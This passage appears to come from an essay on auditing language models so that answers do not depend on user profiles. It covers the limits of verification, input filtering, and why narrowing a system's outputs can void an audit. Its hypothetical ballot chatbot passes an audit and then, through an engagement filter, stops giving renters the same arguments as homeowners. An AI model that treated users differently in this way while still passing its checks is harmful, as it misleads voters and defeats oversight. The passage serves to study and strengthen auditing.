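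These methods need a complete description of the system's states and of how it moves between them. A large language model computes each word from billions of numbers, and there are too many possible conversations for a checker to go through. Proving that such a model gives the same distribution of answers for every profile seems out of reach at present, so an auditor has to rely on samples. Samples support conclusions only about the kinds of users and requests in the audit and the version of the model tested.

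If the software never passes a user's profile to the model, the profile can't affect the answer. Engineers can check this without understanding the model, by inspecting or testing the ordinary program that decides what text the model receives. The guarantee covers only the information that program leaves out. With ChatGPT's memory off, the model often still has the user's name and rough location, so a company that wanted to promise that personal information doesn't affect answers about elections would have to remove those as well.

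Whichever method an auditor uses, a change that looks harmless can invalidate the result. A system that satisfies an output rule will still satisfy it after its developer removes some of its possible outputs. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is not true of hyperproperties in general. In their example, a program unpredictably prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If a developer then narrows the program so that it prints only the secret bit, it reveals the secret every time, even though every output it can now produce was possible before.

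The same thing could happen to the ballot chatbot. Suppose it picks at random from the same 36 messages for everybody and passes an audit. The developer then adds a filter that blocks any message that has made similar readers end the conversation. Renters tend to leave when told that their rebate will end, so the chatbot stops telling them. It has no new messages, and every message it still sends would pass the old checks, but renters and homeowners no longer get the same arguments.
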